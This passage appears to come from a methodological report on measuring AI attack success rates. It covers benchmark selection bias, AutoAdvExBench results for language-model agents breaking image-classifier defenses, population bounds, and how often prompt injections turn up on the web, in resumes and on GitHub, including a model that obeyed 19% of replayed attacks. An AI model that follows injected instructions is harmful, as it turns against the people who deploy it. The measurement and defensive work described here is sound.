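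The objection applies to attacks too, because a developer could train a model to resist every prompt in a hard set while making it more vulnerable to other prompts. The attack success rate on that set would fall even though the population rate could rise. Bowman and Dahl suggest testing frequently on a conventional benchmark and holding occasional competitions to compare how hard it is to find valid failures for each system.

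### When a panel of models votes

A panel of several models should reduce the dependence on any one of them. In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (November 2026), Li worked out how much dependence remains. Two well-known benchmarks used such panels. BigCodeBench-Hard, a coding test, kept tasks that fewer than half of the models on a panel solved, among other criteria. MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, removed questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. A similar rule for attacks would keep a prompt if fewer than half of the panel resisted it.

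A model's vote matters only when the other votes leave a prompt one short of the threshold. The panel then keeps the prompt if it succeeds against that model and removes it otherwise. A model's own vote can therefore never lower its measured attack success rate, provided the same responses are used for voting and scoring.

Suppose four models each fail on half of 1,600 attack prompts, and their failures are independent. All four fail on 100 of the prompts, and exactly three fail on another 400, so a test set that keeps the prompts on which at least three models fail has 500 prompts. Each of the four models fails on the 100 and on three quarters of the 400, so the attack success rate against it is 80%. The rate against a fifth model that is just as robust but wasn't used to choose the prompts is 50%.

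The penalty is smaller for real models because they tend to fail on the same items. Li measured the penalty by replacing panel members with outside models, using stored results from two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Penalty with 8 voters | Penalty with a large panel |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 4.07 points | 0.39 points with 96 voters |
| MMLU, the older test behind MMLU-Pro | 6.48 points | 1.03 points with 64 voters |

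A developer who scores new responses instead of the ones used in the vote may still see part of the penalty. On BigCodeBench, Li had panels vote using one format of the tasks and scored their members on another. With eight voters, members still lost 1.24 points, about 30% of the penalty on the original format.

A model can lose points when related models vote on the panel, even if it doesn't vote itself. When half of an eight-model panel came from one family, the scores of that family's other models were 0.66 points lower, relative to models from unaffected families, than with a more varied panel. That is a small effect, but less than a point can decide the order of two leading models.

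Whether a filter changes the ranking depends on how hard the remaining items are. Li compared 75 systems on all the MMLU questions and on those that MMLU-Pro kept. Of the 2,775 pairs of systems, 261 changed order between the two sets, compared with only 16 to 39 for random subsets of the same size. Most of the extra changes involved systems that scored close to chance on the kept questions. Among the 35 systems that scored at least 30% on them, 7 of 595 pairs changed order, which is within the range for random subsets.

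Li then added 79 systems derived from the models on the panel and found 36 reversals too large to attribute to chance. In all 36, the system that fell behind was derived from Llama 2, the family that had held four of the eight votes. MMLU-Pro's makers also reviewed the questions after the vote, and Li can't separate the effects of the review from those of the vote.

Li found no ranking reversal that chance couldn't explain on BigCodeBench-Hard or on two subsets that people had selected from the programming test SWE-bench without a panel. A hard subset can therefore preserve a ranking even when it changes all the scores.

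Li recommends that a benchmark's makers name the models on the panel and their families, state the voting rule and how it treats ties, and keep each model's result on each item. Anyone who compares models on the benchmark should report results for the panel models, and for other models from the same families, separately from the rest. An attack benchmark needs the same information.

### Fifty-one real defenses and 24 exercises

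*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, March 2025) presents an unusually well-documented set of hand-picked targets. It tests whether a language model can, on its own, break defenses that protect image classifiers against adversarial examples (slightly altered pictures). The language models being evaluated are the attackers, so a hard target lowers their score.

Carlini and colleagues began with almost all the papers posted to a large preprint server over ten years.

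| Selection step | What remained |
|---|---|
| Collect papers on all subjects | 612,495 papers |
| Use a simple text classifier to find papers that might concern adversarial examples | Just over 10,000 |
| Use GPT-4o to find papers that might describe a defense | 1,652 |
| Pick by hand those that clearly describe a defense, have public code and differ from each other | 211 |
| Try to run the code | 46 |

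The 46 papers led to 51 implementations because some propose several defenses and some defenses have more than one version of the code. Most of the 211 dropped out because the researchers couldn't get the code to run within a few hours. The usual reasons were outdated software libraries and missing instructions, neither of which has much to do with how secure a defense is.

The selection steps left 51 varied research defenses whose code still runs. Carlini and colleagues deliberately included only one or a few of the dozens of variants of adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from attacked pictures. A share of the 51 therefore can't be read as a share of all published defenses, and even less as a share of the defenses that companies use.

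They added 24 exercises from a Google self-study course, which are also based on published defenses but with the code rewritten to be simple and easy to analyze. The exercises resemble the puzzles in capture-the-flag contests, which people use to practice computer security.

The attacking agent received the defense's code and 1,000 pictures, and had to alter the pictures within a fixed limit. It worked in four steps:

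1. Get the defended classifier to run on a picture.
2. Make it possible to calculate the gradient that the attack will follow.
3. Try a single step along the gradient.
4. Extend this to an attack with many steps.

An attack counted as a success if it cut the classifier's accuracy by more than half. The table shows results for two versions of the agent, each built on a different model.

| Model running the agent | Exercises broken | Real defenses broken |
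|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% (18 of 24) | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% (13 of 24) | 21% (11 of 51) |

Both agents did far better on the exercises than on real code, but their ranking reversed, so someone who chose an attacker by its exercise score would have picked the one that broke fewer real defenses. With so few targets, chance could explain the difference between the agents on either set, so the reversal is weaker evidence than the gap between exercises and real code.

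Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported newer results when they presented the benchmark at ICML that July. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defenses, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% and 13%. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defenses. These models are now old and the rates are probably out of date, but the comparison of the two Claude models shows that an easy set of targets can hide a large difference between attackers.

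The low rates on real code don't mean the defenses are strong, since earlier papers had already broken several of them. In the March results, no agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of the software library TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 defenses through the first step, which involves no attack. Those targets were hard for this attacker because the code was awkward, and a person who knew the old library might have found them easy.

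Combining the exercises and the real defenses into one score would hide these differences between the agents. The March paper gives the number of real defenses that Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke as 6 in one place and 9 in another. If it was 6, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each broke 24 of the 75 targets, or 32%. Including more exercises would then put Claude 3.5 Sonnet ahead, and including fewer would put Claude 3.7 Sonnet ahead, so the ranking depends on how many exercises are chosen.

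The right mixture depends on the code that real attackers face. Carlini and colleagues warn that their 51 defenses don't represent that code either. Research code is usually messier than commercial code but much shorter, so it could be harder or easier to attack.

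## Generalizing from targets that were not drawn at random

Most evaluators test whatever deployments are at hand, such as their own company's chat site, a free demo, or an open model with its default settings, rather than drawing targets at random or picking them for difficulty. They don't know each target's probability of selection, so they can't compute the Horvitz-Thompson weights. What they can infer about other deployments depends on how much of the population they left out and what they are willing to assume about the untested part.

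### Bounds that need no assumptions

Suppose that the kinds of deployment an evaluator tested make up 40% of the population, and attacks on them succeed 10% of the time. Nobody has attacked the other 60%. The population rate is

P = 0.40 × 10% + 0.60 × U = 4% + 0.60 × U,

where U is the success rate on the untested kinds. U can be anything from 0% to 100%, so P lies between 4% and 64%. More attacks on the tested kinds can't narrow this range. If the 10% came from 200 attacks, sampling error would widen the range to roughly 2% to 66%, and a million further attacks would only bring it back to 4% to 64%.

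Statisticians call a quantity partially identified if the data are compatible with more than one value of it. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), William Cochran tried bounds like these in 1953 for surveys with missing data, but abandoned them because they were often so conservative. The economist Charles Manski took up the idea in 1990 to study cause and effect.

The width of the range equals the untested share, which depends on the quantity being estimated. In the running example, plain chats make up 70% of deployments, document readers 25% and email agents 5%, with attack success rates of 5%, 30% and 80% respectively. When deployments are weighted by possible damage, the shares become 35%, 25% and 40%.

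| Kinds tested | Range for the average deployment (true rate 15%) | Range weighted by damage (true rate 41%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chats | 3.5% to 33.5% | 2% to 67% |
| Plain chats and document readers | 11% to 16% | 9% to 49% |
| Email agents | 4% to 99% | 32% to 92% |

An evaluator who leaves out only the email agents misses 5% of the deployments but 40% of the possible damage.

These ranges assume that the tested deployments of each kind represent the rest of that kind. Without that assumption, if an evaluator attacked 40 conveniently chosen deployments out of 10,000 and 10% of the attacks succeeded, the population rate could be between 0.04% and 99.6%, because only 0.4% of the population was tested. Treating a few deployments as representative of their kind can produce large errors. In the experiment with role prompts from a public collection, the success rate on a single model ranged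 from 4% to 64%, depending on the role.

### Narrowing the range

An evaluator who knows something about the untested kinds can narrow this range. If earlier tests of similar systems make it reasonable to put U between 5% and 50%, the population rate lies between 7% and 34%. The range is now 27 points wide, which is the untested share (60%) times the remaining uncertainty about U (45 points).

*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error in Election Polls* (2024) applies the same rule to people who don't answer pollsters. In one example, a pollster who knows nothing about the nonrespondents has a margin of error of 49.3 points, even with unlimited responses. Assuming that between 30% and 70% of the nonrespondents support the candidate reduces this to about 20 points.

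A weaker assumption might be that the untested kinds of deployment are at least as vulnerable as the tested ones, perhaps because they have more tools. That would raise the lower limit from 4% to 10% and leave the upper limit at 64%. The assumption may not hold, because a more elaborate deployment isn't always more vulnerable. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's chat site than with no system prompt.

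Manski, in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty*, calls the general trade-off the "Law of Decreasing Credibility", which holds that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. An evaluator can account for this by publishing both the range that requires no assumptions and the narrower one, and stating the assumption that narrows it. Readers who reject the assumption can then use the wider range.

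### When two systems could change places

A buyer often only wants to know which of two systems is safer. Suppose system A's attack success rate is 5 points lower than system B's on the tested kinds, which again make up 40% of deployments. Li derives a threshold for how different the untested part must be to reverse such a ranking. The derivation is for benchmarks that omit part of the population they are meant to represent, but the same algebra applies to deployments.

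Let D be the gap on the tested kinds (B's rate minus A's), D′ the gap on the untested kinds, and W the untested share. The gap over the whole population is

(1 − W) × D + W × D′ = D − W × (D − D′).

The order therefore reverses when the change in the gap, D − D′, exceeds D/W, which here is 5/0.60 = 8.3 points. Since A leads by 5 points on the tested kinds, it falls behind overall only if it is more than 3.3 points worse than B on the untested kinds.

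| Untested share | Change in the gap that would erase a 5-point lead | How much worse A must then be on the untested kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 points | 45 points |
| 30% | 16.7 points | 11.7 points |
| 60% | 8.3 points | 3.3 points |
| 90% | 5.6 points | 0.6 points |

Experiments have found changes much larger than 8.3 points. In the OpenClaw tests, the attack success rate for GPT-5.3-Codex was 14 points higher than for GLM-5 when attacks came by email and 16 points lower when they came through local documents, so the gap changed by 30 points between the two channels.

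If more than half of the population is untested, no gap between A and B on the tested part is large enough to show which has the lower attack success rate overall, unless we make assumptions about the rest. Suppose 40% is tested, and every attack there succeeds on B and none on A. That gives A a lead of 40 points in the overall rate, but the untested 60% could shift the difference by up to 60 points in B's favor. With only 20% untested, a tested gap of more than 25 points would be enough. Li audited ten well-known benchmarks for recommendation, search and similar tasks, and could measure the excluded share for seven. It ranged from 20% to 99.97%, and six of the seven excluded more than half.

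Such reversals happen, though perhaps not often. One of the benchmarks tests programs that predict missing links between word meanings in WordNet, a database of English. It leaves out 71,094 of the 112,199 word meanings it could cover. Li trained several programs on the full set and compared 15 pairs of them. On the meanings the benchmark includes, a program called DistMult beat one called ConvE by 0.57 points. The break-even change was 0.90 points and the actual change was 2.53, so ConvE came out 1.04 points ahead on the full set.

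None of the other 14 pairs reversed. The one reversal disappeared when Li weighted the excluded meanings to match the included ones' mix of rare and common entries. Anyone who cares mainly about common words would therefore have no reason to switch to ConvE.

### When the threshold fails

The threshold works only for quantities that are averages over deployments. The share of attack goals achieved on at least one deployment, for example, is not an average, so its values for the tested and untested deployments don't determine its overall value. If attackers achieve half of the goals on the tested deployments and half on the untested ones, the overall share can be anywhere from 50%, if the two halves contain the same goals, to 100%, if they have no goals in common.

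Li proves a similar result for mean reciprocal rank, a score that depends on how high the right answer appears in a list. Two programs can lead a third by the same margins on both parts of the list, yet one beats the third on the full list and the other loses to it.

The tested gap must also be measured with the attack goals, judge and number of attempts that the claim about the whole population refers to. Li warns that the threshold guarantees nothing about a gap copied from a leaderboard with different test items, and that the evaluator has to remeasure it.

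When the untested share differs between attack goals, the evaluator has to weight each goal's change in the gap by its untested share before comparing the average change with the threshold. Suppose a claim covers two goals, and A leads by 6 points on the tested deployments for both. For the first goal, 20% of the relevant deployments are untested, and the gap is the same there. For the second, 80% are untested, and the gap shifts by 20 points against A. On average, half of the deployments are untested, so the threshold is 12 points. The unweighted average change is only 10 points, but A still loses overall by 2 points because the goal with the larger change also has the larger untested share. The weighted average change is 16 points, which exceeds the threshold.

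An evaluator can use the threshold to plan a test of whether the order really reverses, which the threshold alone can't show. Li suggests sampling the excluded part until the results rule out a change large enough to reverse the order. In the 5-point example, suppose attacks on the untested kinds also succeed 10% of the time against A and 15% against B. About 200 attacks per system, on randomly drawn deployments of those kinds, would then give an 80% chance of ruling out a reversal (treating the tested gap as exact). That is a modest number if the evaluator can get access to those deployments.

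### Reweighting the targets at hand

An evaluator who has tested every kind of deployment, but in the wrong proportions, can use post-stratification. This means sorting the targets into groups after the test, calculating the success rate in each group, and averaging those rates, weighted by each group's share of the population.

Suppose a team that builds email agents tests 200 of them, along with 60 document readers and 40 plain chats. It can expect 160 + 18 + 2 = 180 successes out of 300, a raw rate of 60%. Weighting each kind's success rate by its share of the population brings the estimate back to 15%.

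The formula is the same as for a stratified sample, but the justification is weaker. When the evaluator draws at random within each group, the tested deployments differ from the rest only by chance. Without random draws, the evaluator has to assume that they don't differ in any way that affects the attack success rate.

Li names two conditions for this kind of adjustment, taken from research on applying trial results to people outside the trial. The evaluator must have measured the traits that alter the result, and every unit must have had some chance of being in the test.

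As an example of the first condition failing, suppose that half of all document readers have a filter, and that attacks succeed on 10% of those with a filter and 50% of those without. If 45 of the 60 tested readers happen to lack a filter, the measured success rate against document readers will be 40% instead of 30%, and the post-stratified rate will be 17.5% instead of 15%. An evaluator who recorded which readers had filters, and knows that half of all document readers have them, can correct the error by splitting the readers into two groups. Without that record, the evaluator could not detect the error from the results.

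The second condition fails if the evaluator only had access to readers without filters. Weighting cannot then make up for the filtered readers, because they have no results to weight. They are 12.5% of all deployments, so the population rate could be anywhere from 14% to 26%. The no-assumption bounds apply again, but only to the filtered readers.

To tell whether the second condition holds, the evaluator has to know how the targets were chosen, not just which ones were tested. Li points out that a fixed rule and a random draw can produce the same list of targets, even though only the draw gave every other unit a chance of being selected.

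Meeting one of the two conditions also makes the other harder to meet. Splitting the targets by more traits makes it more plausible that all the important traits are covered, but it leaves fewer targets in each group. In the earlier example with 400 possible configurations, 300 targets would leave at least 100 groups empty.

Weighting on too few traits contributed to a large error in surveys of COVID-19 vaccination. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared these surveys with official counts. A survey of Facebook users weighted its answers by age, gender and state but not directly by education. People with no more than a high school education made up 39% of US adults but only 21% of the weighted sample, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. By May 2021 the survey overestimated the share of adults with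 a first dose by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey that did weight on education and race was still 14 points too high, so omitting those traits can't fully explain the error.

### Carrying a rate over to another population

The same arithmetic can estimate the attack success rate for a population that the evaluator never tested. If a second provider's customers run 50% plain chats, 30% document readers and 20% email agents, the estimate for that provider is 27.5%, using the rates from the running example. This estimate assumes that each kind of deployment is as vulnerable there as in the original population. The assumption would fail if, for example, the second provider's email agents asked the user before sending anything.

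With many traits, an evaluator can replace the groups with a statistical model. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed such a method for ratings of AI responses, where the available raters and conversations differ from those the system will meet in use. Applied to deployments, it would work like this:

1. Train a model on the tested deployments to predict the success rate from a deployment's traits.
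2. Average the model's predictions over the new population.
3. Calculate the prediction errors on the tested deployments, giving more weight to deployments of a type that is more common in the new population than in the test.
4. Add the weighted average error to the average prediction.

The method is called doubly robust because the estimate is valid if either the predictions or the weights are good enough. If the predictions are perfect, there are no errors to correct, so bad weights don't affect the estimate. If the weights are right, the correction removes whatever bias the predictions have.

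Guerdan and colleagues tested it on one invented dataset and two based on real conversations, varying how far the available ratings differed from the target. The table shows how often a nominal 95% confidence interval contained the true average.

| Method | Invented data | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the available ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Reweighting alone | 0% | 0% | 7% |
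| RePPI, which uses predictions but ignores the biased selection | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, best version | 100% | 93% | 86% |

On PRISM, reweighting alone had an average error of 25.5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.3 for the plain average and 0.5 for the doubly robust method. Weights estimated from text can be extremely uneven, so a few cases may dominate the result. An evaluator who reweights by something as complicated as the wording of a system prompt may have the same problem.

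The method still assumes what Guerdan and colleagues call "no concept drift", meaning that cases with the same measured traits get the same ratings on average in both populations. This is the earlier condition about measured traits, and no estimator can remove the need for it. Nobody seems to have tried the method on attack success rates, where an unmeasured filter could easily violate the condition.

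### Large samples with a small bias

An evaluator with a convenient sample may hope that size will make up for the lack of random selection. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed how little it helps. For any sample, however it came about, the error of the plain average is exactly

estimate − P = ρ × √[(1 − f)/f] × σ.

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcomes across the population. The remaining factor, ρ, is the correlation across all deployments between being tested and falling to an attack. It is positive if the evaluator tends to test vulnerable deployments and negative if they tend to test safe ones.

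Random selection keeps ρ close to zero, at around 1/√N for a population of N. Other ways of selecting don't. Measured in the standard errors of a random sample of the same size, the error is ρ × √(N − 1), so it grows with the population. If ρ is 0.05, which most people would call negligible, the estimate is off by 5 standard errors in a population of 10,000 deployments and by 50 in a population of a million.

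Meng used a large survey from the 2016 US presidential election to estimate ρ for people who said they would vote for Donald Trump. The estimate was about −0.005, meaning that Trump voters were very slightly less likely to say so in the survey. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400. A conventional confidence interval would be tiny and would almost certainly miss the truth, and Meng warns that more data makes this false confidence worse.

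In the running example, suppose that deployments on which an attack would succeed are twice as likely to be tested as the others, perhaps because public demos are easier to reach and less well defended. The measured success rate will then be about 26% instead of 15%, however many targets are tested. The usual 95% interval would run from 22% to 30% with 500 targets out of 10,000, and from 25% to 27% with 5,000. A random sample of only 10 deployments would typically come about as close to the true rate as either of these tests.

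The vaccine surveys had errors of this size. The Facebook survey collected about 250,000 responses a week, but Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April 2021 it was less informative than a random sample of 10 people. Another survey recruited about 1,000 people by mail and gave tablets and internet access to those who had no internet. Its estimate was off by about 4 percentage points in mid-May.

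*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, September 2026) demonstrated the problem on conversations with chatbots. It used the original PRISM data, in which people graded every response they received on a scale from 1 to 100. All 68,371 grades are available, so the true averages are known. At the start of a conversation, participants saw responses from up to four models and chose one to continue with. Later they chose between two responses at each turn. The chosen responses averaged 81.7 and the rejected ones 54.1.

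Kawano and colleagues drew samples in which a chosen response was only 0.54 times as likely to appear as a rejected one, and analyzed them as if they were random. When the sample covered 5% of the responses, the correlation between selection and grade was only about 0.03 in magnitude. But the bias persisted as the samples grew, and the share of 95% intervals that contained the true value fell well below 95%. Adding a model's predictions of the grades didn't fix this, because the correction for the model's errors came from the same biased sample.

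The researchers built in this bias on purpose, but made it about as strong as in a typical opt-in online survey. They note that in practice, conversations often reach human graders because of a complaint or an automatic flag. An attack success rate calculated from flagged conversations would have the same problem.

An evaluator can't estimate ρ from the sample, because the sample contains only deployments that were tested. Meng suggests taking plausible values from similar studies where the true value later became known, as it does after an election. Evaluators of AI systems have hardly any such studies. A provider could create one by attacking a random sample of its customers' configurations and comparing the success rate with the rate from its usual test targets.

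The formula also accounts only for selection. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the vaccine study, objects that the formula leaves out the other ways a survey can go wrong. Meng does state that the formula requires trustworthy recorded values. For an attack success rate, this requires a judge that is always right. Any judge errors are in addition to bias from selection.

### From test prompts to real traffic

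Attack prompts, like targets, are usually chosen for convenience, and it is easy to read too much into a run of harmless responses to them. Kaur proved that such a result puts no upper limit on the harm rate in real use unless something connects the test to real use.

For example, suppose that a model gives harmful responses to one group of prompts and to no others. The group makes up 0.1% of the prompts a test draws from and 90% of the prompts the model receives in use. A test with 520 random prompts will miss the group 59% of the time. When it does, the evaluator can correctly state, with 95% confidence, that the harm rate on the prompts the test draws from is below 0.57%, even though 90% of real prompts lead to harm. The real harm rate can be arbitrarily close to 100% if the group is rarer in the test and more common in use.

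Kaur calls the missing connection a linking assumption. One such assumption is that no type of prompt is more than R times as common in use as in the test. The harm rate in use is then at most R times the rate in the test, so with R = 10, the bound of 0.57% becomes 5.7%. The same reasoning applies to deployments. In the earlier example with 100 random deployments of each kind, plain chats made up 70% of the population but only a third of the sample, so 300 failed attacks gave a bound of 2.1% instead of 1%. If the evaluator never tested some kind of deployment, R has no limit, and the only bound comes from that kind's share of the population.

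Kaur compared ordinary user queries with attack prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests. The attack prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the user queries, whether Kaur compared word frequencies or meanings. This gives an idea of how much the prompts in a test might differ from those a model receives in use.

On two further measures, the benchmarks are about as far from each other as from the user queries. Kaur concludes that the two benchmarks combined don't represent real traffic either. Agreement between low success rates on both is therefore not evidence about ordinary use.

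These distances measure how much the texts differ, not how often they lead to harm. Very different sets of prompts could have the same success rate, and a small change of wording could give similar sets different rates if it gets past a model's training. The comparison shows that it is risky to assume results from one set apply to another, but it can't be used to correct those results.

As Kaur cautions, the comparison left out real attacks, and benchmarks of harmful requests are supposed to differ from ordinary questions. The benchmarks could be very different from everyday traffic and still be similar to what real attackers send, and that similarity matters most for an attack success rate. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks. For prompt injections, Khodayari and colleagues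 found roughly 15,400 examples on the web, which are a start but don't include what attackers send to private inboxes.

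## Allowing for exposure to attack and for change over time

An attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed, so it doesn't measure how often attacks happen. An agent that is never attacked is safe even if 80% of attacks would succeed. At 200 attacks a day, a success rate of 1% is enough to make an agent fail on most days. To predict how many attacks will succeed, an evaluator also needs to know the deployment's exposure, meaning how often it is attacked. Exposure and success rates both change over time, so a prediction can go out of date even if the test behind it was sound.

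### From a rate to a number of compromises

The expected number of successful attacks is

expected compromises = encounters × success rate.

Suppose a company's agents read 200,000 web pages a day, one page in 10,000 carries a prompt injection, and each injection succeeds 5% of the time. On average, the agents encounter 20 injections a day and one succeeds. If the encounters are independent, about 37% of days will have no compromises and about 26% will have two or more.

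The exposure may be much less certain than the success rate. If anywhere from one page in 100,000 to one in 1,000 could carry an attack, there could be anywhere from one compromise every ten days to ten a day, even if the evaluator has measured the 5% success rate precisely.

Multiplying two averages also assumes that exposure and weakness are unrelated. Suppose the company runs 100 agents, and injections succeed 32% of the time against ten of them and 2% against the other 90. The average over the agents is still 5%, and together they still receive 20 injections a day.

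| Who meets the 20 injections | Met by the ten weak agents | Met by the other 90 | Expected compromises a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents equally | 2 | 18 | 1.0 |
| Mostly the weak agents | 15 | 5 | 4.9 |
| Only the other agents | 0 | 20 | 0.4 |

The product of the averages is right only in the first row. In general, if deployment i meets eᵢ attacks a day and each succeeds with probability pᵢ, the expected number of compromises across N deployments is

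Σ eᵢpᵢ = N × (ē × p̄ + C).

Here ē and p̄ are the average exposure and the average success rate, and C is the covariance between exposure and success rate, which is positive if the more exposed deployments tend to be weaker. A company that knows each agent's share of the encounters can use it to weight that agent's success rate. In the second row this gives a rate of 24.5%, and 24.5% of 20 is 4.9.

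### How common injections are on the public web

Khodayari and colleagues, who collected the real injections discussed earlier, also measured how common they are. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. This half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), and the search found 27,860 matches. After reviewing these to remove tutorials, news articles and similar content, they were left with 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million.

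The other 3,300 or so injections in Nakibly and Babo's (2026) collection came from searching Censys and Shodan for the same kind of phrases. Those searches return only matches, so they give no total to divide by, and these injections can't count toward the prevalence. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* gives the web's rate as roughly 13 per million, but that figure divides the injections from all three sources by the addresses from Common Crawl alone.

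The 9,676 pages belong to only 285 hosts. An agent that never visits those hosts would encounter none of these injections, while one that works through every page on one of them could encounter hundreds in an afternoon. Real encounters are therefore much less evenly spread than the independent encounters in the example.

What the injections aim at also matters. The table covers all three sources, and one injection can have several aims.

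| Aim | Injections (of 15,387) |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Keep personal data or copyrighted text from being reused | 4,093 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Site operators placed about four fifths of the injections in Common Crawl, often to fend off programs that copy their content. The figure of 8 pages per million far overstates a company's exposure to data theft. The 13 attempts at theft were on 10 pages, which is less than one page in 100 million even if all 10 came from Common Crawl.

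Khodayari and colleagues' trials, described earlier, tested 100 differently worded injections by having models summarize the pages that contained them. The models followed the injection 1.6% of the time overall, with rates of 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for closed commercial ones. Each distinct wording had the same chance of selection however many pages carried it, so these rates aren't weighted by how often an agent would meet each injection. An injection also counted as successful if the model merely departed from the summary, for example by replying in German.

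With these figures, the company reading 200,000 pages a day would encounter about 1.6 pages with injections each day. If its agents used small models and read pages as plain text, the setting with the highest success rate (8%), it could expect about one compromise every eight days. With a commercial model that had a 0.6% success rate, it could expect about one every hundred days.

Those estimates assume that the agents read a cross-section of Common Crawl, which is unlikely. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites and most concentrated on sites ranked between 100,000 and a million. Job listings and shopping sites had higher rates, even among some of the more popular sites. The count is also a lower bound, because the search missed unusual wordings, text in other languages and pages behind a login. A site can also show an injection to AI agents and a clean page to everyone else.

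### Exposure in resumes and on GitHub

Some deployments encounter far more injections than a web browser does. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) describes candidates who hid lists of skills, copied job requirements or an extra certification in their resumes, usually as white text on a white background. *ResumeShield* (2026) reports hidden injections in about 1% of roughly 200,000 resumes. At that rate, a screening program that reads 200 resumes a day would encounter about two injections a day, slightly more than the agents that read 200,000 web pages.

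GitHub has the opposite pattern. Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments for text that people can't see but an AI agent receives. They confirmed 2,281 cases of hidden text addressed to AI, or 16 per million. Two thirds were notes from projects to their own agents. Only 43, or about one in 3.3 million items, were attacks, meaning attempts to turn somebody else's agent against its owner.

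That average describes few projects well. Of the 43 attacks, 19 targeted projects run by six technology companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. These projects had adopted AI agents early and publicly, and their exposure is much higher than average.

Some evidence from GitHub also suggests that the most exposed agents are the weakest. Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models, each acting as the kind of agent that the attacker had targeted. Four models never carried out an attacker's instruction. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest, complied in 8 cases (19%). Seven of those eight attacks targeted agents that sort incoming bug reports. These agents run on every new report, including those from strangers, which Nakibly and Babo say makes small, fast models the natural choice. They collected only one response per attack and simulated the tools, so the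 19% is a rough figure. But a company that multiplied the average attack success rate across its agents by their average exposure would probably predict too few compromises.

### When attacks are rare, most alarms are false

Computer security had to deal with rare attacks long before language models. An intrusion detector watches a computer system and raises an alarm when something looks like a break-in. Its usefulness depends on the base rate, the share of all activity that really is a break-in:

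share of alarms that are real = b × d / [b × d + (1 − b) × f].

Here b is the base rate, d is the share of intrusions the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless activity that sets it off.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small network that produces a million log records and has two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million. If the detector catches every intrusion, 66% of its alarms are real when it raises one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, but only about 2% are real when it raises one per 1,000. The detection rate matters much less. If the detector catches only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms are still real at one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records.

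Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor for an intrusion detector, because staff who see mostly false alarms soon ignore every alarm. The remedy is to judge a detector by the share of its alarms that are real at a realistic base rate. In this example, a detector needs a false-alarm rate of around one in 100,000 to do well on that measure.

The same arithmetic applies to detectors for prompt injection. Suppose a detector catches every injection and wrongly flags 1% of clean pages. On a benchmark in which half the pages contain injections, 99% of its alarms would be real. On 200,000 ordinary web pages, it would flag about 2,000 clean pages and fewer than two pages with injections, so less than one alarm in a thousand would be real.

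Measurements of exposure have this problem too. In the GitHub study, a language model labeled 1,019 items as attacks, but human reviewers confirmed only 32. The reviewers found the other 11 attacks among items the model had labeled differently. Counting every item the model labeled as an attack would have made attacks look 24 times as common as they were.

### Malware tests with the wrong mix and the wrong dates

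Published scores make malware detection look almost solved. Detectors are usually measured by F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of malware caught, and is 1 for a perfect detector. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) noted published F1 scores of up to 0.99 for Android malware and suspected that the tests used unrealistic data.

They collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. They chose that share as a compromise between estimates for Android apps in general, which ranged from 6% to 18.8%. They then tested two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, while varying the share of malware and the dates of the apps. In the usual method, the training and test apps both come from all three years, so the detector has already seen relatives of the malware in the test. In the realistic version, they trained each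 detector on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from 2015 and 2016.

| Detector and share of malware | F1, dates mixed | F1, trained on the past |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| DREBIN, 90% malware | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| MaMaDroid, 10% malware | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| MaMaDroid, 90% malware | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Testing with the wrong proportion of malware hides the effect of using apps from the wrong dates. When 90% of the apps are malware, MaMaDroid's performance hardly seems to decline over time. But a program that called every app malware would score 0.95 on that mix, and only 0.18 if 10% were malware.

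Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for such tests. Every app used for training must be older than every app used for testing. The malware and the harmless apps in each test period must come from the same dates, because otherwise a detector can learn to tell old apps from new ones. The share of malware in the test must match the share in real use.

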